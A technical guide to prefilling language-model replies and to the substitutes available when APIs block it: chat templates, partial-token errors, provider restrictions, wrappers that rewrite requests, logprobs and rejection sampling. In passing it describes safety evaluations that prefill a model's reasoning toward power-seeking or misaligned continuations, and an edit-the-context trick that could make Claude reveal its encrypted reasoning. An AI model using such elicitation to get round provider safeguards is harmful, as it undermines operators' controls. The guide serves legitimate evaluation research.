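# Token-level elicitation of language models when API prefilling is unavailable

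## What prefilling does and what it measures

In prefilling, an experimenter writes the first words of a language model's reply, called the prefix, and the model continues from them. In direct prefilling, the experimenter sends the prefix through the model's API (the interface programs use to send requests to a hosted model) as the start of the model's own message. Researchers use prefilling to measure the probability of an answer, to set the form of a reply, and to see how a model continues text it did not write. Some commercial APIs no longer allow it, including Anthropic's for its newer Claude models.

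### Tokens, turns and the chat template

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to one and make up the next-token distribution. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence, runs the model again, and repeats. APIs that report the probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A logprob of −0.22 means a probability of about 0.80.

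*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) has a compact notation for this. M(· | x, p) is the next-token distribution given a prompt x and a partial reply p, and the probability of a whole reply y with H tokens is a product:

P(y | x) = M(y₁ | x) × M(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × M(y_H | x, y₁ … y_{H−1})

Prefilling depends on the distribution being defined for every p, including openings the model would almost never produce itself, and on the formula having no term for who wrote p.

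A conversation also reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Each message has a role (system, user or assistant), and a message with the assistant role is an assistant turn. The chat template turns the list of messages into a token sequence, adding control tokens that mark each message's role and end. Formats can differ even between models built on the same base. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B: one wraps user messages in a pair of instruction markers, and the other labels every role. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* lists the usual symptoms of using the wrong markers: the model echoes the user, carries on both sides of the conversation, or stops in the wrong place. Another error can occur when a script renders the template as text and then tokenizes that text separately, because the second step can add another copy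 of the beginning or end token. This error is harder to notice because the decoded prompt looks almost the same.

An ordinary request then runs as follows:

1. The template writes out the messages in order and closes each with an end-of-turn token.
2. It adds the marker that opens a new assistant turn.
3. The model generates from that point until it produces an end-of-turn token of its own.

In a prefilled request, the last message is an assistant message that contains the prefix. The template writes the marker that opens the assistant turn and then the prefix, but leaves out the end-of-turn token, so the model's first generated token comes right after the prefix. In the Hugging Face library, the `continue_final_message` setting does this. The `add_generation_prompt` setting starts a new turn instead, and a request that uses both returns an error.

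Some chat templates add tokens between the opening marker and the reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) lists what several models' templates place just before the reply. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off, it is the assistant marker followed by an empty pair of thinking tags. The next-token distribution depends on these tags, so an experimenter who builds the sequence by hand and leaves them out measures a different distribution.

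### The formula

Write r₁, r₂, … , r_n for the tokens that follow the prefix. Direct prefilling draws them from

P(rest of reply | prompt, prefix) = ∏ P(r_i | prompt, prefix, r₁ … r_{i−1}), with i running from 1 to n.

By the definition of conditional probability, the same quantity is

P(prefix followed by rest | prompt) ÷ P(prefix | prompt).

A prefilled request gives the distribution that would remain if one collected the model's ordinary replies and discarded those that did not begin with the prefix. This takes one request, however rare the prefix is. But conditioning on the prefix divides out its probability, so the output does not show whether the model would open with it in half its ordinary replies or in one in a million.

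### How Mistral and DeepSeek expose it

To prefill a response with Mistral's API, the experimenter adds an assistant message to the end of the list and sets its prefix field to true. In the sample request, the user asks for the capital of France, the prefix is "The Capital of France is", and the API returns the whole sentence, including the prefix. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* explains that the model does not generate the prefix, which is part of the input, and shows how to use its length to remove it from the result.

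The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a flag with the same name and function. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* requires the last message to have the assistant role and the request to go to a separate beta address. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also offers logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Anthropic's older interface needed no flag. In the sample from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, ending the request with a half-finished assistant message was enough.

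Providers also differ in whether the returned text includes the prefix. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers one interface, has a DeepSeek example about the 2022 World Cup with the prefix "Argentina". The returned text is only the continuation, beginning with a space. Mistral's output includes the prefix, so a script can trim it by length, but the same script would delete the start of DeepSeek's continuation.

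### Three uses, three target quantities

The target quantity is the exact probability or behaviour that an experiment is meant to measure, and the experimenter should state it before choosing a method. For prefilling, it is always the total probability, given the prompt and the prefix, of the continuations that count as a certain outcome. Uses of prefilling differ in the outcome and in the purpose of the prefix.

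**Reading the token after a stem.** With a short stem such as "Answer:" as the prefix, the goal is to measure the probability of each answer label as the next token. *GLiDE* (2026), a model that returns one probability for each option in a list, ends its prompt with "Answer: (" so that the next token is the letter of an option. This requires only one pass through the network, whereas a written reply requires one for every token.

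For example, a prompt might ask which planet has the shortest day and offer A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus and D. Earth. The table gives made-up next-token probabilities at the start of an ordinary reply and after the stem.

| Next token | Start of the reply | After "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Jupiter | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Let | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.03 | 0.07 |
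| B | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| all others | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the start of the reply, the four letters have a combined probability of only 0.12, because the model mostly opens with a sentence. After the stem, their combined probability is 0.94. Many experimenters then divide by that total, which turns B's 0.80 into 0.85, and a write-up should say which figure it reports. The table also illustrates the conditional formula. If a colon follows "Answer" with probability 0.95, the model opens with "Answer:" in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of its replies and with "Answer: B" in 1.52%. Dividing 1.52% by 1.9% gives B's 0.80 again.

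The 0.80 does not measure the share of ordinary replies that would name Jupiter, since more than half of those replies begin with "The" and give their answer later. Two papers from 2024 compared first-token probabilities with written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *My Answer is C*, the most probable first-token letter of Llama2-7b-Chat differed from the letter in its written answer 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. *Look at the Text* found that Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored almost the same by both methods (53.2% and 53.6%). These models are small and old, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to others, but the two quantities are defined differently for any model.

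An API can accept a prefill without returning token probabilities. One Anthropic example asks for the Latin for "ant", prefills "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token. The output is C, a single draw from the distribution. If the true probability of C were 0.80, a hundred repeats would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.04, provided the sampling settings don't alter the probabilities.

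Prefilling can force a reply to start in a certain way so that the experimenter can measure some property of what follows. According to Anthropic's older prefilling guide, an opening brace makes Claude skip its preamble and write a JSON object directly. DeepSeek's sample code prefills the start of a Python code block and stops generation at the closing fence. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, gives its auditing agent a sampling tool with an optional prefix that the model's response must begin with. The tool returns the prefix followed by the continuation.

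This use of prefilling can have two different measurement targets. If the prefix only sets the format, the target is the share of replies that a program can parse, or the accuracy of the parsed answers, and any other method that produces the same format may work just as well. If the question is how the opening affects the content, the target is the distribution of the rest of the reply given exactly those opening tokens, which is much harder to measure without prefilling.

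Some experiments test how a model continues a given partial text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then prefilled about 25 words of an answer, cut off mid-sentence, and in one condition the text argued for the opposite choice. The target quantity is the probability that, given this text, the continuation returns to the model's usual view instead of siding with the prefix. Safety evaluations have the same structure when they start a model on a transcript of misaligned actions and record whether it goes on.

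Such prefixes are long, which matters for any substitute for prefilling. If a model gave each of 30 prefix tokens a probability of one half, a generous estimate for text that argues against its own preference, it would write that opening unprompted about once in a billion replies. Models can also sometimes tell that they did not write the prefix, which matters more for this use than for a one-word stem.

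### Where the prefix ends

The formula conditions on the prefix's tokens, but experimenters usually think of the prefix as text. Conditioning on the tokens differs from conditioning on the text when the prefix ends in the middle of what would normally be a single token.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. Its English example stops the text "natural language processin" one letter short. Llama 3.2 1B gives "g" a probability of only 0.002 as the next token, although no other continuation makes much sense. The tokenizer always encoded "processing" as one token in the training data, so the pieces "process" and "in" were never followed by "g", and the split itself is evidence that the word is something else. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with "Hello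 wor", after which OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. The intended text is more likely after "Hello" alone, where the model gives the whole token "world", with its leading space, a probability of 0.03.

Xu and colleagues tested this in realistic text by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying part of the repetition, ending at a natural word boundary that fell inside a token. On Chinese sentences, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15% of the time, compared with 94% when the supplied text stopped one token boundary earlier. Across Chinese, German and code, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. English prose is mostly unaffected because its tokens do not run across spaces. In code, however, more than half of all punctuation marks ended inside a longer token with six of the seven tokenizers they examined. The popular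 JSON prefix, a lone opening brace, therefore has the same problem wherever the tokenizer has a single token for a brace and the quotation mark after it.

Xu and colleagues note that the problem rarely arises in chat applications, because special tokens separate the prompt from the reply. Prefilling brings it back, because the model continues the experimenter's text within the same turn, with no special token between them.

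The most common form of the mistake is a trailing space. Most tokenizers attach a space to the front of the following word, so a prefix that ends in a space has already used up part of the next token. Anthropic's API rejected such prefixes with an error. Elsewhere the request goes through, but the results shift. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on multiple-choice questions ending in "Answer:", with the space either in the prompt or inside the letter token. On MMLU no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.5 points, but the top model changed from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11 points. Accuracy was better with the space inside the letter token, so the stem should end at the colon and the experimenter should read the tokens for " A" and " B". *Chat Templates*, part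 of the manual for the common testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, uses the sample prefix "The answer is: " with a space at the end, so anyone who copies it should check the resulting tokens first.

Experimenters who control the decoding can correct the problem. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and generates a new one that must begin with the removed text. In the repetition test, token healing raised Qwen3-32B from 5% to 94% on code but only from 16% to 83% on German. ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, considers every valid token sequence that covers the text and reached 100% on all three kinds of material. Through a hosted API, experimenters can normally change only the prefix. If the provider publishes its tokenizer, they can encode the prefix and the expected continuation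 separately, encode them again as one string, and move the end of the prefix if the two token sequences differ.

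## Finding out what an API allows

Whether an experimenter can use direct prefilling depends on the model, the company that hosts it, the version of the API and, for some newer models, the age of the account. The main condition is an open final assistant turn, one that the model can continue. Five other controls determine which substitutes remain when the API doesn't allow this:

- Switching reasoning off. Many models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and the API withholds, summarises or encrypts it. With reasoning on, the visible reply depends on that text as well as on the prompt.
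- Setting the temperature. A temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most probable tokens.
- Reading logprobs.
- Forcing a tool call, which makes the model answer by calling a function that the experimenter has defined.
- Editing earlier turns. Past-turn insertion needs this, because it places a complete, invented assistant turn earlier in the conversation and then asks a further question.

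### Anthropic's Claude models

The table gives the rules as of December 2026, mostly from Anthropic's *Thinking*. "Error" means the API rejects the request with status code 400. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a reply. "Newer accounts" are those created on or after August 31, 2026. The restricted-access Mythos models follow the same rules as the Fable models with the same number. Anthropic's API returns no logprobs for any Claude model.

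| Claude model | Open final assistant turn | Reasoning off | Non-default temperature | Forced tool call | Editing the context before reasoning that the request sends back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Yes, with reasoning off | Yes | With reasoning off, in older API versions | Yes, with reasoning off | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Error | Yes | With reasoning off, in older API versions | Yes | Yes |
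| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Error | Yes | Error | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Error | Up to "high" effort | Error | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Error | Error | Error | Yes | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Error | Up to "high" effort | Error | Yes | Error on newer accounts |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Error | Up to "high" effort, with a special setting | Error | Error | Error on newer accounts |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Error | Error | Error | Error | Error on newer accounts |
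| Fable 5.2 | Error | Error | Error | Error | Error on all accounts |

Anthropic still described prefilling as a "powerful technique" in its mid-2025 documentation, but withdrew it in February 2026 with the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the reason that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It suggests a replacement for each common use, such as structured outputs for JSON. None of the uses it lists is a measurement, so this reasoning doesn't cover an experimenter who needs the model's output distribution after an exact opening.

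The small Haiku models supported prefilling until Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* notes that Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill when reasoning is off, but Haiku 5.5 doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026, and Opus 4.5 will be retired on January 22, 2027. Haiku 4.5 will then be the last prefillable Claude model, and Anthropic had promised to keep it only until October 15, 2026. Anthropic hasn't announced its retirement date but gives as little as 60 days' notice, so a study that starts on Haiku 4.5 now can count on only about two months. Amazon Bedrock and Google's own hosting of Claude set separate retirement dates. Researchers can also request continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program.

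These retirements also affect replication. Of the three Claude models in Wang and colleagues' prefill study (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), only Haiku 4.5 will remain available to ordinary customers on Anthropic's own API after January 22.

Anthropic has also restricted sampling. Since Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, its newer models have returned an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two limit sampling to the more probable tokens. Anthropic says all three parameters no longer apply to current models and recommends prompting instead. The API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects them on every model, whatever their value. Experimenters who want to prefill Haiku 4.5 at a chosen temperature therefore have to request an earlier API version. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list new client libraries that use the October version by default,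 so a routine software update can change the version an experiment uses.

The fixed default for top_p on the newer models is 0.99, and a request for 1 returns an error. At each step, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 0.99 and discards the rest. This barely matters for common answers, since a token with probability 0.80 will appear at most about 81% of the time. But it can remove rare tokens completely, and repeating the request will never produce them.

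Newer models give the experimenter less control over reasoning. Reasoning was off by default on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 (June 2026) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) can always reason, and a request to disable reasoning returns an error. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects the usual "disabled" value, but it accepts "between_tools", which stops the model from reasoning before it replies. Opus 5.5 may still skip reasoning on simple questions, so repeated replies to one prompt can include some with hidden reasoning and some without. The experimenter should record which replies used reasoning.

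Fable 5.1 dropped support for forced tool calls on September 1, 2026, and Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also reject them. Models that still accept them begin the response with the tool call and include no reasoning.

### Reasoning blocks and edited conversations

When a Claude model reasons, the API returns a thinking block containing an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The client sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. On models with what Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API also checks whether the system prompt, the tool definitions or any earlier messages have changed since the model produced the block. If they have, the request can fail.

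Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Without the check, its support article *Preserved thinking* explains, a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation abuse there, and extended it to every account with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The only reason Anthropic gives for removing prefilling, by contrast, is that its models have improved.

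An experimenter can still insert text into past assistant turns if the request contains no thinking blocks. Anthropic confirms that the ban on prefilling does not affect assistant messages earlier in the conversation, and a client can omit earlier thinking blocks outside tool use. The check matters when an experimenter lets the model reason in one turn, rewrites part of the conversation, and measures the next reply with the original reasoning still included.

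That request returns an error on Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.1, an account created before August 31 can send it successfully, and the model still receives the old reasoning. The same script on Fable 5.1 could therefore work for one laboratory and return an error for another. Setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block` removes the affected blocks, and the model answers without them.

In other cases the API removes reasoning without returning an error. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, this happens when the new model can't read the earlier model's blocks, or when blocks from Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 come from an unlinked account. A research group that replays a collaborator's saved transcripts could lose the reasoning this way. The response field `input_transformations`, which requires a beta header, lists the removed blocks. Experimenters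 who edit or replay conversations should turn it on and save it.

### OpenAI, Google and open-weight hosts

With providers other than Anthropic, an experimenter has to rely more on testing, especially for the newest models. The last column of this table lists what to test before using each provider.

| Provider | Open final assistant turn | Other controls | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not on GPT-5.5 | Several GPT-5 models return logprobs only with reasoning off | All six controls on GPT-6 |
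| Google | Mixed results for Gemini 3 models | | All six controls on Gemini 4 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, with a prefix flag at the beta address | Up to 20 logprobs per position | Whether the prefix comes after the reasoning |
| Mistral | Yes, with a prefix flag | | Logprobs and reasoning for the chosen model |
| Fireworks | Yes, for open-weight models | | Whether the model starts reasoning after the prefix |

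OpenAI returns logprobs for some GPT-5 models only when reasoning is off, so experimenters shouldn't report them as the model's confidence in answers that it reasons about. When a model reasons first, the probability of its first visible token depends on the reasoning it has just written. Another run would produce different reasoning and possibly a very different probability, so the overall probability of an answer would be an average over many runs. GPT-6 may have different rules, so an experimenter should request logprobs at each of its reasoning settings and note which requests succeed.

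The evidence on Google's models is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash continued cut-off sentences when Wang and colleagues tested them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. But *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being told not to, left Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 out of its prefill test because it couldn't verify that either endpoint could continue an assistant message. These findings are compatible, since a model can finish a broken sentence even if the server has closed the assistant turn. A natural-looking continuation is therefore weaker evidence of prefill support than a documented interface.

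Even a host that supports prefilling may not give a usable continuation. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that write their next step as a program in a language called SPELL. Its experiments used Fireworks to prefill the start of the program for three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models succeeded in one of 192 attempts at tasks, and 86 attempts ended in fatal errors, often because the model wrote reasoning tags inside the program. An experimenter who only parses the final answer could mistake such errors for poor ability, so it's important to read some raw continuations before collecting data.

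Experimenters who run an open-weight model on their own hardware control every input token and can avoid these problems. *Thinking Inertia* did this for three Qwen models, starting each reply with "The answer is". However, the results apply only to models whose weights are available.

### What one evaluation suite lost

The restrictions have already changed what safety evaluations can test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, a tool in which one model audits another by simulating scenarios and looking for misaligned behaviour. Each audit starts from a short seed instruction that describes what to test, and Petri 2.0 came with 181 of these instructions.

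Of these, 23 mentioned prefilling, and the researchers judged that eight depended on it. One of the eight is for the auditor to start the target's reasoning with unfinished thoughts that could lead it to express power-seeking goals. None of the four main target models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) supported partial prefilling, so the researchers used these eight instructions only with Haiku 4.5. They had already excluded 24 others for unrelated reasons, which left 149 for the main experiments.

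The eight removed instructions are about 5% of the 157, a small share of the suite's average score. But all eight put words in the target's own turn, so the suite gives less evidence about how the main targets continue text they didn't write. Scores from before and after the removal also cover different sets of instructions, so a fair comparison between Haiku 4.5 and a newer model would use only the 149 that both can run.

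### Probing an endpoint

The provider's documentation is the best place to start, and some of it is machine-readable. For example, Anthropic's Models API has fields, such as `capabilities.thinking.types.disabled.supported`, that show whether a model accepts each way of turning reasoning off. The experimenter should then send real requests with the model, software and account that the experiment will use.

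Wang and colleagues tested for prefilling by sending an assistant message that stopped mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and checking whether the model continued it. A model failed if it started again with a greeting or repeated the prefix. They required three successes out of three, and only 23 of 75 combinations of model and provider passed. Testing each combination matters because the same model can behave differently from one provider to another.

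The other controls need their own probes:

1. For reasoning, use a difficult question, because a model that can choose whether to reason may skip it on an easy one. Read the count of reasoning tokens in the response instead of looking for reasoning text, which newer Claude models omit by default. Anthropic reports this count as `thinking_tokens`.
2. For temperature, ask for an arbitrary choice, such as a number between 1 and 100. Send the request 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times without the setting. If the answers vary just as much in both batches, the endpoint is probably ignoring the temperature.
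3. For logprobs, send an identical request several times at each reasoning setting. The first visible token should have almost the same logprob every time if no hidden text comes before it. Large changes suggest that the model is still reasoning.
4. For forced tool calls, define a trivial function and require the model to call it on a question that it would normally answer in prose.
5. For edited turns, get a reply that includes reasoning, change one word of the first user message and send the whole conversation back. On Claude models, turn on `input_transformations` to see whether a successful request kept the reasoning or lost it.

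### When software rewrites the request

When an API doesn't support prefilling, the best outcome is a clear error, because the request fails and no false data reaches the results. A user of the forum software Discourse posted one such error in *Discourse AI* after moving from Claude 4.5 to 4.6: "This model does not support assistant message prefill."

Some software avoids the error by changing the request. Since April 2, 2026, Agno, a framework for building AI agents, has added a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefilling. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes this as a compatibility fix. According to Agno's *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*, the added text is "continue" by default, and the setting turns on automatically for Claude 4.6 and later. This keeps an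 application running, but it changes what an experiment measures.

Suppose a wrapper turns the prefix "I prefer coffee because I" into a finished assistant turn and adds a user message reading "continue". The model's reply may well begin "enjoy the smell", as a prefilled reply would. But the probability is now conditional on a closed turn and an additional request, so this is past-turn insertion. Wang and colleagues' probe could still pass. Other wrappers instruct the model in the system prompt to begin with the prefix, and the output can again look normal.

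Four tests can reveal this kind of change:

- Send the request through the same software to a model whose provider rejects prefilling, such as Sonnet 4.6. If a normal reply comes back, something has rewritten the request. A successful test on Haiku 4.5 doesn't show how the software treats newer models, because Agno applies the change only where prefilling is unsupported.
- Record the outgoing request by pointing the client at a local server. The last message should have the assistant role and contain exactly the prefix. This finds changes made by a library on the experimenter's computer, but not changes made by a remote service.
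- Compare input token counts. Send one request with the prefix as the final message and another that explicitly adds a user message reading "continue". If the API reports the same number of input tokens for both, it probably received the same conversation twice.
- Use a prefix that asks for the last user message, such as "The user's last message, word for word, was" followed by an opening quotation mark. A genuine continuation should give the original question, while "continue" would reveal an added message. Models can misquote, so this test should only support the others.

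Software can also discard settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that OpenRouter ignores temperature, top_p and top_k on Sonnet 5, and that the request still succeeds. A request sent directly to Anthropic with a temperature of 0.5 returns an error. An experimenter who sets the temperature to 0 through OpenRouter and gets one reply per question could therefore report a random sample as the model's most probable answer.

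Default settings can also differ between hosts. Sonnet 5 reasons by default on Anthropic's API, but on OpenRouter the user has to turn reasoning on. A minimal request that leaves out the reasoning settings can therefore measure the model with reasoning on one host and without it on the other. Before June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored the reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the setting on, so the same script could give different results in May and July. Each batch of results should include the full request and response, the host, the API and library versions, and the date, so that such differences can be traced.

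## Measuring by sampling without touching the prompt

An experimenter who can't prefill a reply can still measure a good deal by sampling ordinary replies to the original prompt. Because the prompt stays the same, there is no risk that rewording it changed the answer. However, this method takes many requests, and some openings are so rare that no realistic number of requests would produce them.

### Reading a list of logprobs

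Some APIs return logprobs, including OpenAI's and Google's for many models, according to *LLMbench* (2026). For each position in the reply, the response lists the most probable tokens, often up to 20, with the logprob of each. One request can therefore give a token's probability to several decimal places.

An answer's probability can be split across several entries in the list, which then need to be added up. For example, "red", "Red" and the versions of both with a leading space are four different tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), which compares token probabilities with the odds that a text implies, adds up all four. Likewise, an experimenter who reads only the token " B" misses any probability the model gives to "B".

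An answer can also be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models answer survey questions, subtracts the total of the listed probabilities from 1 and divides the remainder equally among the missing options, capping each at the probability of the least probable option on the list. Suppose A has 0.70, B has 0.20, C has 0.04, the other 17 tokens total 0.03, and D is missing. The remainder is 0.03, so D gets 0.03. But no missing token can be more probable than the last one listed. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0005, the rule overstates D at least sixtyfold, and it is better to report D as "below 0.0005". The problem may never come up with only a few answer letters. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, the letters were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20 tokens.

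A harder limit is that the list covers only the reply the model wrote. In the planet example, 1.9% of ordinary replies open with "Answer:", so without prefilling it takes about 53 requests on average to get the probabilities after that colon. One such reply is enough, because its list gives the probability of every letter.

Requests for logprobs can also fail without an error. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers testing GPT-5 models found that using one of the two relevant parameters alone produced a normal response without logprobs. On GPT-5.2, asking for two or more alternatives per position caused a server error. A script should therefore check the length of every list it receives.

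### Counting replies

Anthropic's API returns no logprobs, so on Claude models the experimenter has to count. If a token opens h of n replies, h/n estimates its probability p. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.2 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500), or about 0.018. Roughly 95% of such experiments would give an estimate between 0.165 and 0.235. Halving the error takes four times as many replies. The relative error is larger for rare openings. For example, 1.9% of replies open with "Answer:", so a sample of 500 would contain about ten of them, and the standard error would be 0.006, about a third of the probability being estimated.

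If the token never appears, the estimate is 0 and the formula gives an error of 0, which is too small. If the token's true probability is p, the chance of not seeing it in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about −ln(0.05) / n, or roughly 3/n. Zero hits in 500 replies therefore rules out only probabilities above about 0.6% at the 95% level.

Both calculations describe the distribution that the provider samples from, which can differ from the model's own. On newer Claude models, the fixed top_p of 0.99 can remove any token with a probability of up to 1%, so if a token hasn't appeared after about 300 draws, further draws don't lower the upper bound on its probability under the model itself. A user in the OpenAI thread claims that GPT-5 models have a forced top_p of 0.98, which would keep that bound from falling below 2%.

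Anthropic's fixed temperature causes less trouble because its value is 1, the temperature at which sample frequencies estimate the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns the 0.8 into 0.94, so 500 draws would give a precise estimate of 0.94 instead of 0.8. Where the API allows a choice, the experimenter should set the temperature to 1.

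### Rejection sampling

To learn what follows a prefix, the experimenter can use rejection sampling, which means sending the unchanged prompt many times and keeping only the replies that begin with the prefix. If x is the prompt, s the prefix and r the rest of the reply, the probability of a particular r among the kept replies is P(s, r | x) ÷ P(s | x), which is the conditional formula for direct prefilling. The kept replies therefore have exactly the distribution that prefilling would produce under the same sampling settings. The share of replies kept also estimates P(s | x), which prefilling can't supply.

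Filtering sampled replies by their opening matches a prefill exactly when the filter compares tokens, but filters usually compare text. A text filter for replies that begin with a brace also keeps those whose first token is a brace and a quotation mark together. This avoids the partial token problem, but the results won't match a direct prefill of a lone brace. A filter for "The" also keeps replies that open with "There", unless the experimenter checks the next character.

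Hidden reasoning breaks the match more seriously. If the model writes reasoning z before the visible reply, the survivors follow

P(r | x, s) = Σ P(z | x, s) × P(r | x, z, s), summed over every possible z

The first factor is P(z | x) × P(s | x, z) ÷ P(s | x), so filtering raises the share of reasoning that tends to lead to the prefix.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's reasoning about the planets ends confidently half the time and in doubt half the time. After confident reasoning, it opens with "Answer:" in 30% of replies and continues with B in 95% of those. After doubtful reasoning, the figures are 2% and 50%. The filter keeps 15% of all replies from the confident runs and 1% from the doubtful ones, so 94% of the replies it keeps follow confident reasoning, and 92% of those it keeps give B. If the experimenter could insert "Answer:" after the reasoning in every run, B would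 follow 72.5% of the time. A prefill with reasoning switched off would give another figure, such as the 80% in the earlier table. The 92% correctly measures how often the model gives B when it has reasoned and then chosen that opening itself, but it doesn't estimate either of the prefilled quantities.

Rejection sampling is therefore a true replacement for prefilling only when the model doesn't reason first. On models that can always reason, the lowest effort setting may come close. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude through its public API. Token counts for Fable 5.1 at lowest effort matched the length of the visible answers, which suggests no reasoning, though the audit kept no log of the counts. An experimenter can save `thinking_tokens` for every reply and drop replies where it is above zero. The remaining replies all have the same tokens before the visible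 text, so the derivation applies to them again.

The expected number of requests is the number of surviving replies wanted divided by P(s | x). Collecting a hundred replies that open with a token of probability 0.2 takes about 500 requests. If the prefix has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.3, P(s | x) is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and a single surviving reply takes about 170,000 requests. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, which can run with reasoning off. With a 200-token prompt and 50-token replies, 500 requests cost just over a dollar and 170,000 cost about $380. A hundred surviving replies with the ten-token prefix would cost about $38,000.

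Sampling a rare opening takes even more requests with chat models, because their training concentrates probability on a few openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995, and its twentieth about 0.0000003. The study forced the model to begin with each of the top 20 tokens in turn and measured how often the final answer was correct. Without prefilling, an experimenter would need about three million requests for every reply that opens with the twentieth token.

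### Written answers and stated probabilities

All of these methods can measure the first token accurately and still mislead an experimenter who wants to know the model's answer. Two 2024 papers mentioned earlier show how much the first token and the answer can differ. *My Answer is C* tested six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models on the MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues, repeating each question ten times with the options in a different order each time.

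On MMLU, the first-token letter and the written answer disagreed less often in larger models. They disagreed 13.2% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model and about half the time for the smallest, while the three Mistral models ranged from 9.0% to 15.1%. Refusals accounted for some of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions, and comparing only the probabilities of the letters misses a refusal that begins with "I". Prompt wording also mattered. When the instructions included the sample answer "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

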